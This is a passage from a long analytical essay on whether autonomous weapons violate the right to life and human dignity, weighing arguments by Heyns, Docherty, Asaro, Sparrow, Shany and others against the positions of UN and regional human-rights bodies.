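The legal premises are well established. The UN Human Rights Committee restated them in 2018 in its general comment on the right to life, and added that police may not use potentially lethal force merely to stop a harmless fugitive. But the premise that a machine cannot judge is a forecast. Docherty called the necessary advances highly unlikely in the foreseeable future and cited a 2013 letter in which more than 270 scientists shared her doubts. She also saw little prospect of a machine intelligent enough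 to talk somebody down. This is now her weakest prediction, since software that can hold a long conversation is common, although calming a frightened man with a knife is harder.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because human officers sometimes kill arbitrarily too, and the robot's record would need to be compared with theirs. Docherty responded to the uncertainty with the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible damage. Someone who expects robots to shoot fewer people could apply the same principle to the lives lost by waiting to deploy them.

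Docherty observed that an autocrat could use robots against protesters without fear of mutiny, whereas even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people. This makes the right to life relevant to large-scale repression. She treated an arms race as a separate reason for a ban, alongside the human-rights ones.

### The same right in wartime

The right to life adds much less in war because, on the International Court of Justice's reading, IHL determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. Docherty accepted this reading. Her argument about the battlefield is therefore the one made in *Losing Humanity*, that a machine would kill arbitrarily if it mistook civilians for fighters or killed too many civilians for the military gain. This argument won't persuade anyone who believes that machines can follow IHL.

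Several American scholars believed that at least some autonomous weapons could be used lawfully in some places. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) quoted them at length to rebut them. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, and his co-author Jeffrey Thurnher held that lawyers should ask whether the weapons complied with rules that states already had. Schmitt denied that the weapons were unlawful in themselves, since "[n]ot every battlespace contains civilians". He thought software could estimate the likely harm to civilians and, in theory, the military advantage, though robust assessments of advantage were unlikely soon. He and Thurnher argued that until then human operators would make the subjective judgements, though sometimes earlier than they do now.

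Human Rights Watch replied that deciding to launch a weapon is different from deciding to attack. The usual test of proportionality is whether a reasonable military commander would have made the strike. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon relies on the manufacturer's predictions about conditions that may change before the weapon fires. The two sides disagree about when a human must make the judgment. The ICRC demands that the commander judge every possible strike in advance, which is feasible only if the weapon's task is narrow. The ICRC's position seems the most workable of the three, and it supports tight limits more readily than a complete ban.

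Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban would not work and that the existing laws of war could regulate autonomous weapons. They conceded that proportionality is partly an ethical matter of how much weight to give each variable. Human Rights Watch took this as support for its own case, because many people would object to machines making moral determinations. But as Anderson and Waxman describe it, the system's designers set the weights and the machine applies them. The better objection is that nobody can decide in advance how much a civilian's life should count against a military advantage that is not yet known.

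Critics of a ban imagined an autonomous weapon hunting mobile nuclear missile launchers, with millions of lives at stake. Human Rights Watch recalled that defenders of cluster bombs used to describe a strike on a lone target in an empty desert, while armies went on dropping the bombs on towns. This is a fair warning about how armies behave, but it doesn't make the desert strike unlawful, and the organisation's case for a treaty didn't depend on that. It wanted new law partly because IHL governs mainly the use of weapons, while a treaty could also prohibit developing and producing them before an arms race began.

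Ronald Arkin's objection was more damaging, because it appealed to the same concern for life as the campaign did. He argued that machines would be less likely than soldiers to attack civilians, since they would not act out of fear or anger, though he admitted that "daunting problems" remained. Docherty answered that people also feel compassion and a reluctance to kill, which restrain them. Both claims are about how people and machines behave on average, and neither side had data on the machines.

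In *To Use AI or Not to Use AI* (2024), Yuval Shany, the law professor who steered the Human Rights Committee's general comment through its drafting, supports Arkin more than one might expect. He argues that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who tire and take revenge, and he expects machines to be more accurate eventually. A force that risks no soldiers could also adopt stricter rules, such as firing only after the enemy has fired. Some lawyers think that states would then have a duty to use the machines.

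Shany also notes that such a force might lose the mercy that decent soldiers show when IHL would let them kill. They may capture an enemy instead, hold back from shooting a child soldier, or spare retreating men who are unlikely to return. A machine that applied the rules to the letter would do none of this, and the battlefield could become deadlier without anyone breaking the law. Shany answers that programmers can write some mercy into the rules, for instance by forbidding the use of lethal weapons against children in all circumstances.

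Human rights law has a little more room for this concern than IHL does. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018), Shany told his colleagues that a killing that breached the rules of precaution or proportionality would automatically be arbitrary, but that obeying those rules would not automatically satisfy the right to life. The final text describes killings that comply with IHL as "in general" not arbitrary. The Committee gave no example of a lawful act of war that would be an exception, so the phrase gives campaigners little support.

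### Who would answer for the killing

The right to a remedy covers reparation as well as prosecution. Reparation may include compensation and guarantees that the violation will not recur. A failure to investigate can itself breach the Covenant. Docherty argued that prosecutors would often find nobody to charge when autonomous weapons were involved, because each likely defendant would have a good defence.

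Punishing the robot would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. A person who builds or launches a weapon in order to kill unlawfully is guilty under the ordinary rules, but such cases would be rare among states that generally respect the law, and intent is hard to prove. Her main worry was a killing that nobody intended or foresaw.

The commander is the next person who might be held responsible. The law does not normally punish superiors for what their subordinates choose to do. It makes an exception, called command or superior responsibility, for those who knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Docherty thought this doctrine fitted robots badly. An officer without engineering training might be unable to foresee, and so prevent, what a complex machine would do in a new situation, and he could not punish the machine afterwards.

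Victims might instead sue the manufacturer or the programmer. In the United States, Docherty found two obstacles. Courts protect a military contractor against claims of faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. Contractors also owe no duty of care to the people the armed forces target. Other countries have their own rules, but she considered the American ones significant because the United States led development of the technology. Even where the law allowed a claim, few families of the dead could afford to bring one. And if officers expected the manufacturer to take the blame, they might use the weapons more recklessly.

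The argument about commanders is the weakest part, because it treats the weapon as a subordinate. In law the weapon is equipment, and the person who uses it may be directly responsible. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was not a lawful target, a prosecutor could start with the operator who reportedly sent the drone towards it and whoever gave the order, without relying on command responsibility. If a commander releases a weapon whose strikes he cannot foresee, on the ICRC's view he is at fault for releasing it.

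Even if everyone took proper care, the machine could still kill the wrong person. Armies already face such cases when a missile's guidance fails, and the law usually treats them as accidents. The state can investigate and pay compensation without convicting anyone, and Docherty herself noted that the right to a remedy extends beyond prosecution. Legislators could also make the state that deploys the weapon liable whatever the cause, which would close much of the accountability gap without a ban. But if accidents became routine, a state could kill many people unlawfully without any of its officials committing a crime.

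Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic devoted a separate report, *Mind the Gap*, to accountability in April 2015. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists four more joint reports up to August 2018, none of which is mainly about the right to life. The last of them, *Heed the Call*, returned to the Martens clause. Human Rights Watch kept making the right-to-life argument, and made it at length again in 2025, but for most of the years in between it gave more attention to the law of war and meaningful human control.

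### What the human-rights bodies adopted

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African Charter, addressed autonomous weapons in its own general comment on the right to life, adopted in Banjul in November 2015. Kebebew's *Africa, The AfCHPR on the interplay between human rights and IHL* reprints the main passages. The Commission wrote that police officers using advanced technology "must remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". For combat it used milder language, saying that any machine autonomy in choosing human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control".

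The Commission accepted that in hostilities IHL determines which killings are arbitrary, so the combat rule needs some other basis. It presented the comment as its perspective on an existing right rather than as a new standard. Kebebew, who wrote the case for law students, asks them whether human rights law regulates means of warfare at all. This is the obvious challenge to the combat rule. The police rule doesn't face that difficulty, and it goes further than Docherty's argument because it applies however well the machine performs.

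Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) also concentrated on policing. When it released the paper, Amnesty said that the debate about warfare was getting the attention it deserved while police use was "still being widely overlooked", and it called for a ban in both. In a written statement to the Human Rights Council, it included robots with "less lethal" weapons because these can kill too. It also invoked the right to security of the person, which protects people who are injured but survive. States in Geneva were discussing only "lethal" autonomous weapons in warfare, so their talks would not have covered a police robot firing rubber bullets at a crowd.

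The UN Human Rights Committee took longer to agree. Shany told the Committee that, during the first reading of its general comment, members could not reach consensus on a sentence about new weaponry and put it in square brackets. They adopted a paragraph on the subject at the second reading, in April 2018. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018), the chair, Yuji Iwasawa, warned at that meeting that members should interpret the law as it was and not introduce new obligations for states. Christof Heyns, by then a member, took part in the later stages, and the Committee adopted the whole comment that autumn.

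The final paragraph requires states to consider the right to life whenever they develop, buy, sell or use weapons. Its example is autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", which raise difficult questions about the right to life and legal responsibility. States should not develop or operate them, in war or peace, "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and with other relevant international law.

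Shany describes this as a moratorium and says the Committee did not call for an outright ban. The wording puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, which is a gain for the campaign. It also resembles the legal review of new weapons that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, and Shany thinks that review influenced it. Schmitt and Thurnher could accept much of the paragraph, since they too would ask whether a given weapon complies with the law. The Committee's next paragraph, on weapons of mass destruction, is far stricter. In it, the Committee declares their threat or use incompatible with respect for the right to life and tells states to destroy their stockpiles. It could have written about autonomous weapons in the same terms but set a condition instead. General comments do not bind states, although they carry weight as the Committee's reading of a binding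 treaty.

### What an accurate machine would change

Heyns (2017) sorted the objections to autonomous weapons under two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?". The first covered poor targeting and lack of accountability. The second was whether robots should have the power of life and death at all, and Heyns thought that giving it to them might violate the right to life as well as the right to dignity.

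The accurate machine would settle most of the first question. It would recognise that the man on the landing had locked himself out, and wait. It would fire only if he attacked the neighbour and nothing less would stop him. Necessity, last resort and proportionality would still bind the police, but they would no longer be reasons to keep the robot away. The robot might even shoot less often than officers do, because officers may fire to save their own lives and a robot has no need to. Docherty's premise that no machine can make such judgements would be false, at least judged by results.

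A defender of the premise could say that arbitrariness depends on how a decision is made as well as how it turns out. The Committee's general comment supports this by including injustice, unpredictability and a lack of due process among the marks of an arbitrary killing. The Committee considers a death sentence after an unfair trial arbitrary, even if the defendant was guilty. By analogy, a killing might be arbitrary because no person considered the case, even if a person would have reached the same decision. The analogy works best for planned killings, such as a drone strike on a named suspect, where there is time to deliberate. It is weaker for an officer who fires in a split second or an artillery crew that never sees its targets. Neither holds anything like a hearing, and the law does not treat their killings as arbitrary merely because of that.

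The right to a remedy would also lose much of its force, because a machine that never killed unlawfully would leave no crimes to prosecute. The duty to investigate would remain. The Committee expects states to review lethal incidents involving police, and a state can hardly show that a killing was lawful if nobody can reconstruct why the weapon fired. When Committee members debated whether states should disclose their criteria for attacks in war "where possible", Mauro Politi objected that the phrase would let autonomous weapons controlled by artificial intelligence escape the requirement, and the Committee settled on "in general" instead. An accurate weapon that kept intelligible records could meet such demands, so they restrict how the weapon is designed but do not rule it out.

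The African Commission's rule for police would still prevent an officer from handing the release of force over to a robot, however good the robot's judgment, because it requires the officer to control that release personally. The Commission gave a practical reason for the rule, that control must be "capable of ensuring respect for the rights of any particular individual". An accurate machine might ensure that respect better than the officer would, and the Commission does not explain why the officer's control would still matter.

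## Is it an offence to human dignity to be killed on a machine's decision?

If a robot protected people better than a police officer could, anyone who still wanted the officer in control would need a reason that does not depend on results. Campaigners usually appeal to human dignity because, as Koch explains in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, an objection from dignity is categorical and would still hold if the technology changed. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, advised campaigners to put the dignity objection first. But people who make this objection mean several different things by it, and some of those would also rule out much of ordinary warfare.

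### What dignity means

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) begins with recognition of the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family, and the preamble to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights adds that human rights derive from that dignity. Neither text defines dignity, and in both it is mainly the reason people have rights. Human Rights Watch accordingly treated it as an underlying principle when it applied it to autonomous weapons in 2014. Heyns went further, arguing from the African Charter that people have a right to a dignified life and that killing by machine would violate it, as Amanda Sharkey recounts in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018).

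The Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity" against prisoners, the wounded and others who are no longer fighting. Campaigners want to extend this protection to the moment of killing, when the target may be an armed enemy who can lawfully be shot.

Many of them take their idea of dignity from Immanuel Kant. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, explained his view in 2018 on the ICRC's law blog, where contributors write in their own names. Kant held that human beings can recognise universal moral principles and act on them. He called this capacity autonomy, in a sense unrelated to the autonomy of weapons, and considered it the source of each person's dignity. He believed that a person has an inner worth that nothing can match, unlike a thing with a price, which we can replace with something of equal value. Kant concluded that we must never treat people merely as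 a means to our ends.

People cannot lose their inherent dignity. Prisoners in a concentration camp keep it even while the guards act as though they had none. The complaint about autonomous weapons must therefore be that someone who uses one fails to respect the victim's dignity. Critics who are not pacifists must also explain why a soldier who kills with a rifle does not fail in the same way.

### Two deaths at a checkpoint

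Two fighters from the same unit walk towards separate enemy checkpoints. Each carries a rifle, and neither is wounded or trying to surrender, so the law of war lets the other side shoot them. At the north checkpoint, a soldier watches one man through a sight, decides that he is an enemy and fires. Nobody is on duty at the south checkpoint, where a mounted gun compares the other man's outline, body heat and rifle with a target profile that an officer loaded that morning, finds a match and fires. Both men die instantly from the same kind of bullet, without seeing what shot them.

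The gun is accurate and would not have fired on a farmer or on a fighter with his hands up. If the dignity objection is sound, the man at the south checkpoint has suffered a wrong that the man at the north checkpoint has not.

### Reduced to a data point

Heyns asked in his 2013 report whether it might be "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives overall. He did not use the word dignity in that passage. He cited the philosopher Robert Sparrow's description of people being treated like vermin, and said it called to mind a "mechanized pesticide". Later he did appeal to dignity, and wrote that death by algorithm treats people as "pests or objects". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, in a passage quoted by Symons, in *Banning killer robots*, complained that algorithms would translate lives into "numerical values". Their reasoning comes to this:

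1. Every person has a worth that no measurement can express, and others must treat them accordingly.
2. An autonomous weapon registers a person only as readings that do or do not fit a profile.
3. To kill someone because the readings fit is to treat that person as an object to be cleared away.
4. Treating a person merely as an object violates their dignity.

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes how a weapon that relies on machine learning processes the readings. Engineers train the software on labelled pictures, which it processes as grids of numbers for brightness and colour. It then assigns each new image to a category with a percentage of confidence. It classifies the man at the south checkpoint as a probable member of a category that other people defined, and nothing specific to him can affect the result unless the designers allowed for it.

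But the soldier at the north checkpoint hardly treats his target as an individual either. He sees an outline and a rifle, and knows nothing about the man's family or why he enlisted. The law of war does not require him to find out, because enemy fighters are lawful targets as members of a group. An artillery crew knows even less, since it fires at coordinates and may never see anyone. A landmine responds only to weight. Heyns accepted the comparison with mines and wrote that states had banned them partly because of this kind of objection, although the treaty's preamble focuses on the civilians whom mines kill and maim. Artillery is the harder comparison, because almost nobody wants to ban it.

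A human killer who recognises his victim as a person may still not respect him. If the soldier at the north checkpoint had known the man before the war, hated him, and shot him in the stomach so that he would die slowly, he would have recognised him as a person and treated him far worse than the gun treated the other man. The gun may still have violated the other man's dignity, since there may be several ways to do that. Koch asks whether modern weapons that kill at once might even be an improvement on the imprecise ones that have left people to long and degrading deaths.

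Renic and Schwarz reply that the offence lies in how the target was chosen, so it makes no difference that the bodies look the same. They think people deserve not to be hunted by systems that cannot weigh their moral worth. Part of their case is that machines miss many of the things that make someone a legitimate target or not, especially in cities, but that part would not apply to an accurate machine. The rest of the objection is that when the gun fired at the south checkpoint, nobody was aware that its target was a man. This is a real difference between the two deaths, but the same is true of most people killed by artillery, so an objection based on it would be hard to confine to autonomous weapons.

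### A decision that could have gone otherwise

Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, took due process as his model. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro 2012), he argued that states and soldiers have a duty not to delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force, and that a human being must judge whether the killing is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case".

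Asaro describes due process as the right to question a rule, or whether it fits the circumstances, before someone who can understand the question. A computer might make fewer mistakes than a judge, but he thinks no level of performance would entitle it to replace one, because human judgement is part of what justice is. He holds that killing needs the same kind of judgement, since it is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and nobody can guarantee that without human control. Heyns drew similar comparisons, noting that sports officials let machines call the lines but courts do not let them decide cases, and that legal systems around the world are reluctant to try people in their absence.

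Asaro accepts that his standard is demanding for human beings too. An untrained person who presses a button to approve a stream of suggested targets, with no time to think, may be "no better than an automaton". If software recognises fighters better than soldiers can, he would use it to advise the soldiers.

Heyns also valued the mercy that soldiers sometimes show when the law would let them shoot. He feared that relying on machines built only to meet the legal minimum might mean giving up hope of a better world. He later wrote that the target of an autonomous weapon has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

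The soldier at the north checkpoint might have noticed that the man was very young, or weeping, and lowered his rifle. He didn't, so the men stopped at both checkpoints are dead, and the one killed by the machine at the south checkpoint missed only a chance of mercy. Denying him that chance could still be a wrong, even though nobody has a right to mercy. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives anyone sentenced to death the right to seek a pardon, but not the right to receive one. The drafters evidently thought a condemned person should be able to ask another human being for something that the other may refuse. If that is reasonable for a prisoner, it isn't absurd to want it for a fighter on a road, though he will rarely get the opportunity to speak.

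Nobody under an artillery barrage can appeal to the gunners. Heyns left room for this, since he objected to losing the moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". A gun that replaces a sentry therefore takes away the chance to appeal to a human, while a weapon that replaces an artillery battery does not. This is the only version of the dignity argument that distinguishes the checkpoint from the barrage without relying on convention, and most people seem to draw the same distinction when they judge war. The argument is least comfortable when applied to the soldier who shot his old enemy in the stomach. The victim could appeal to him, but it did no good, and most of us would still rather face the automated gun.

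Asaro's stricter standard is harder to reconcile with artillery, unless the gunners' decision about a place counts as a decision about the people in it. But then the officer at the south checkpoint also made a decision about whoever came up the road. The philosopher Deane Baker argues similarly that the weapons carry out the intentions of those who employ them, and that no one cedes the decision to kill to a machine. Renic and Schwarz, who report his view, respond by citing the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who says that designing a machine to make all the critical decisions without human control does delegate responsibility to it.

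Baker and Chengeta can both be right that the officer decided on a rule for shooting people and that nobody decided whether to shoot this man. They disagree about whether the rule is enough. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman thought the objection came down to a principle that "one either accepts or does not". Asaro replied that the principle is already implicit in the law, which assumes throughout that people will interpret and apply it. He shows convincingly that lawmakers assumed humans would make the decisions, but they had no alternative, so it is less clear that they would have insisted on humans if they had.

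### Respect between enemies

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, started from an essay by Thomas Nagel on the rules of war. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even killing him, must be aimed at him as a subject. Shooting a fighter can meet this standard because it responds to the threat he poses, but killing his child to demoralise him cannot. The rule that soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians therefore expresses respect for each of them as a person. When a machine picks the target, there seems to be no one to relate to him as a person, and Sparrow says that in a sense nobody decides whether he lives or dies.

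He then found a weakness in this argument, which treats the robot as the killer when it might be only a tool an officer uses to kill. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know whom it will hit. Someone laying a mine cannot know, because who will step on it isn't yet settled. If respect is possible in those cases, it is presumably possible for the officer who loaded the profile at the south checkpoint. Sparrow notes that the more advocates praise these weapons' capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapons are mere tools. But he thinks some planned weapons will have no agency, and for those the objection fails.

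Sparrow therefore turned to convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared understandings. A survey had found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, which Sparrow interpreted as a widespread belief that making someone liable to be killed by a robot treats them like vermin. On this view, the killing at the south checkpoint insulted the man in the way that desecrating his body would have. Sparrow admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty. Some weapons that are now prohibited, such as chemical weapons, were widely accepted until people were persuaded that they were wrong in themselves. *Non conscious on conscious violence* similarly argues that being killed by something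 without consciousness does not necessarily violate dignity, and that people first have to settle how to express respect for conscious life.

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow in the same journal, under the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argued that the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory", and that a weapon that kills fewer civilians may be consistent with respect. Sparrow had anticipated the point about civilians, arguing that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three, because he owed something to each of the two. This is a fair reply about a machine that merely does better than average, but it does not apply to the accurate machine, which does not make such mistakes.

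Conventions also change. If armies used such guns for 20 years, people might come to find them no more insulting than artillery, and the objection would disappear although the guns were the same. It would be hard, too, to tell when the insult had occurred. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), an article in the online strategy journal The Strategy Bridge, imagines an armed aircraft that a remote operator can switch to autonomous mode. After it has killed someone, only the person at the switch knows whether it violated the victim's dignity. The article concedes that a secret violation is still a violation, like that of a peeping Tom who is never caught. A hidden expression of contempt is a little odder than hidden spying, though we would probably say that a soldier who mutilated a corpse in private had done wrong.

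### What killing by machine does to the killers

Heyns thought autonomous weapons would also compromise the dignity of those in whose name they were used, who would lose the chance to act as moral agents. Renic and Schwarz develop this idea from the history of systematic killing. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three conditions that weaken their inhibitions: an authority approves the killing, the work becomes routine, and the victims no longer seem human. Once the work is routine, people attend to the details of the task and stop thinking about what it means. He added that the killers lose some of their own humanity, because they stop making judgements.

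Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to reproduce all three conditions. Operators would defer to software they do not understand. Designers, programmers and commanders would each perform a small technical part of the killing and would receive the targets as data. Renic and Schwarz cite the Vietnam War and the American drone programme as precedents. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers might treat anyone in loose black clothing as an enemy. Officials first justified drone strikes as a response to confirmed top-level terrorists, but the standard slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery of the strikes "started becoming too easy".

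At the north checkpoint a soldier has to live with having shot a man, while the officer responsible for the south checkpoint may not learn until morning that the gun fired. A single shot is unlikely to corrupt her. The damage Renic and Schwarz describe would come from repetition, and it could also affect artillery crews and people who lay mines. Renic and Schwarz agree that the problem is older than autonomous weapons but say that autonomy makes it worse.

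Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. People did the shooting in Vietnam and fired the missiles from the drones, so these cases show what a system can do to people who kill, but are weaker evidence about people who no longer have to. Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that sparing soldiers the act of killing would protect them from moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something they believe wrong. An accurate machine would further weaken the argument against these weapons, because it would apply the law whatever the state of the officer's conscience. But somebody would still choose where to put the gun, how long to leave it there and whether to continue the war, and an officer for whom killing had become an entry in a log might choose badly.

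### Is the word worth keeping?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks campaigners use the word "dignity" too broadly. In Amanda Sharkey's summary of Birnbacher (2016), *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, he argues that the word adds nothing if every immoral act violates dignity, and that dignity can't protect anyone in particular if it belongs to the human species. He would limit it to a short list of individual rights: not to suffer severe humiliation, to have a minimum of freedom, to receive help in severe need, to have a minimum quality of life, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends.

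On this account, neither death at the checkpoints violates dignity, because soldiers know what war involves. Birnbacher adds that they may have been able to opt out, though this may not be true of conscripts. He is more concerned about civilians who live where such weapons operate. The weapons may be unpredictable, and often only one side will have them, so people might feel a dread severe enough to resemble torture. But a remotely piloted drone can cause the same dread, and an accurate autonomous weapon might cause less once people learned to trust it.

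Pop thinks that Kant's idea, as campaigners use it, does not single out autonomous weapons, because any weapon that harms people against their will attacks their ability to choose for themselves. She also considers the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's account, in which dignity is a high rank that societies once reserved for nobles and now extend to everyone. On that account, being killed by a lower being might be an affront. Pop objects that bacteria would then also violate the dignity of the people they kill. One answer is that an infection is usually nobody's doing, whereas someone installed the gun. But if the affront comes from the person who installed it, we return to Sparrow's question of what using such a gun expresses. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points to the general difficulty that nobody has found an agreed property that all these weapons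 have, that no others have, and that always offends dignity.

Pop would stop using the word "dignity" in this debate until people agree on what it means. Amanda Sharkey believes that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, and she advises campaigners not to rely on this argument alone. She is more convinced by the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters or understand what people are doing, and she sees no good reason to expect that they ever will. If machines do gain these abilities, that argument will fail, but the dignity argument will be no weaker than it is now, which is a point in its favour even if it isn't very strong.

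The Red Cross has used both kinds of argument. In a 2018 paper on ethics, submitted to the government experts in Geneva, it put most weight on the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, which it linked to moral responsibility and human dignity. It held that the way a person is killed matters, including how the decision is made, as well as whether they are killed. It considered the problem worst for weapons aimed at people. In May 2021 it called on states to prohibit those weapons, on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and fighters who can no longer defend themselves.

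That prohibition fits Heyns's argument about mercy well. It would cover the gun at the south checkpoint, however accurate, but not a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, from which nobody could expect mercy anyway. It also goes further than his qualified version requires, because it would forbid using an autonomous weapon against soldiers even where the alternative was an artillery barrage. To justify that part of the ban without citing the risk of error, the Red Cross would need Asaro's stricter principle or Sparrow's conventional one. Its position paper of March 2026 keeps the prohibition but justifies it mainly by the risk of error, which an accurate machine would remove.

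### One death and a million

Heyns called his objection an overriding consideration. If it is wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no other consideration can justify using one, so the wrong is complete when the first man dies at the south checkpoint. A million such deaths are worse in that they are a million such wrongs. But a swarm that kills a million speakers of one language in a weekend involves the same number of offences as a million deaths at checkpoints over 30 years. The swarm is more frightening because it could destroy a whole people, no army would be in a position to refuse the order, and perhaps nobody could stop it. None of this adds to the offence against any one victim's dignity. Some writers speak of the collective dignity of a group or of humanity, which might express the difference, but Birnbacher rejects the idea and Amanda Sharkey finds no consensus about it.

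A strict Kantian may even hesitate to add the deaths together. If nothing is equivalent to a person's worth, it is unclear how several people's worth could outweigh one person's. Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and in 2006 its Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. One of the court's reasons was that the state would be using the passengers as objects to save people on the ground. This reasoning is a strong defence against a government that wants to sacrifice someone for the greater good, but it does little to explain why a threat to a million people is more urgent than a threat to one.

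An absolute rule could still prevent the massacre. If no state may install the gun that kills one man, no state may build the swarm, and there is no threshold to argue about. This is the best case for relying on dignity to guard against mass killing, but it depends on states accepting the rule in full and on the rule requiring the right thing. Asaro demands a considered human decision, and human beings can decide to commit massacres. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered hundreds of thousands of people, many with machetes at arm's length, and every killer could have shown mercy. Requiring human decisions does make massacre harder, since a regime must find enough people willing to carry it out. This is a good argument for the requirement, but it rests on consequences rather than dignity.

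Other large-scale dangers may arise without any machine selecting a person as a target. Amanda Sharkey reports that two Italian scholars, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, warn that autonomous weapons could destabilise the world even if they destroyed only buildings and infrastructure. Tamburrini also argues that swarms able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces would make it more tempting to strike first. Buying such swarms would not offend anyone's dignity, but it might lead to more deaths than all the sentry guns ever built.

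Early in his 2012 article, Asaro mentions the dangers of arms races, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and conflicts that begin or escalate without any political decision. He compares such conflicts to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points in the Dow Jones share index. Yet the benefits he lists for codifying a ban are a clear limit on what armed forces may automate, better-directed investment, protection for the ethical and legal norms of war, and the principle that an automated process cannot give a human life due consideration. The list does not include preventing an arms race or an accidental war. He had not changed his mind about these dangers, but they had no obvious place in a treaty founded on the value of each life.

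Heyns tried to connect human responsibility for each killing with the prevention of large wars. He noted that the people who had personally made the central decisions of the two world wars went on to found the United Nations, and that nearly 70 years had passed without another world war. He attributed this partly to the insistence that humans take responsibility for killing. If machines relieved people of that responsibility, people might lose a reason to avoid the next war. The idea is attractive but historically doubtful, because some of the same leaders had ordered the bombing of cities, and the fear of nuclear weapons may explain the long peace at least as well.

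Renic and Schwarz can account for scale more easily, since the harm they describe grows with repetition. They say that killing by autonomous weapons is not morally close to genocide, but that it would recreate some of the conditions in which people stop restraining themselves. They therefore have reason to fear the thousandth death at the south checkpoint more than the first, because by then the officer may have stopped reading the log. But this is a prediction about how armies behave, which evidence could refute, and a government could try to prevent the harm with audits and better training while leaving the gun in place.

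## What did UN rapporteurs and rights bodies say about larger dangers?

Heyns did not rely only on the dignity argument, which gives little reason to fear a swarm more than a long series of sentry guns. In the 2013 report that brought autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council, he also wrote about wars becoming easier to start, armed groups, hackers, and governments that turn robots on their own people. By a rough count, he gave 15 paragraphs mainly to these larger dangers, 19 to the law of war and legal responsibility, and nine to whether a machine may decide to kill at all, the objection he thought had provoked a strong reaction.

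The summary on his first page does not mention this. It covers only compliance with the law, accountability and the power of life and death.

### Easier wars and spreading weapons

Heyns's longest argument about consequences, in paragraphs 57 to 62, concerns the decision to go to war. People are reluctant to die, to lose those they love and to kill, and he thought this reluctance also restrained governments. If robots did the fighting, the public in the country that owned them might lose interest and leave war to officials as a question of money and diplomacy.

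He connected this with the protection of life by arguing that robots might kill fewer people in each war but more in total, because there would be more wars. He gave no figures, but suppose a government would have fought one war in ten years with soldiers, killing 1,000 civilians. If it fought four wars with robots instead and killed 400 civilians in each, every war would look more humane, but 600 more civilians would die over the decade.

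Heyns considered the objection that the same reasoning would condemn smart bombs, which also spare the attacker's soldiers. He replied that when one side runs no risk at all, the fighting may no longer count as war but as one-sided killing. This reply addresses whether the fighting is fair, but the objection was about how often governments would start wars, and he conceded that drones and high-altitude bombing already raise the problem. He gave a better answer in paragraph 58, arguing that officials may present robots as a cheap alternative to sending troops, but if the public would never have supported an invasion, the real alternative was not to use force. Accurate machines make this danger worse, because a government that can promise few civilian deaths as well as no dead soldiers will find a war easier to sell.

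In paragraph 88 he predicted that the first states to own the weapons would sell them, that others would build their own with varying respect for the law, and that armed groups would get hold of some. Hackers could seize the machines or deceive them with false signals, and criminal cartels or private individuals might then use them against a state. People attacked by robots would have no enemy soldiers to shoot at and might attack the other country's civilians instead. At home, a government could use the machines to crush demonstrations, fight a "war" on drugs or terrorise the population. He cited the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

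Heyns mentions an arms race in only one sentence, in paragraph 33, as an obstacle to regulation. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough to write good rules for it, and later people have invested too much to accept them. Heyns thought a race would complicate matters further, but he did not argue that it would itself endanger peace. He noted elsewhere that the pace of war was pushing slower humans out of decisions, that autonomous systems become less predictable when they interact, and that unlikely errors "can still be catastrophic". Together these observations come close to one of the arms controllers' main fears, that two rivals' machines will react to each other faster than either government can intervene, but he did not connect them. He also set aside sentient robots and "strong" artificial intelligence as not currently at issue.

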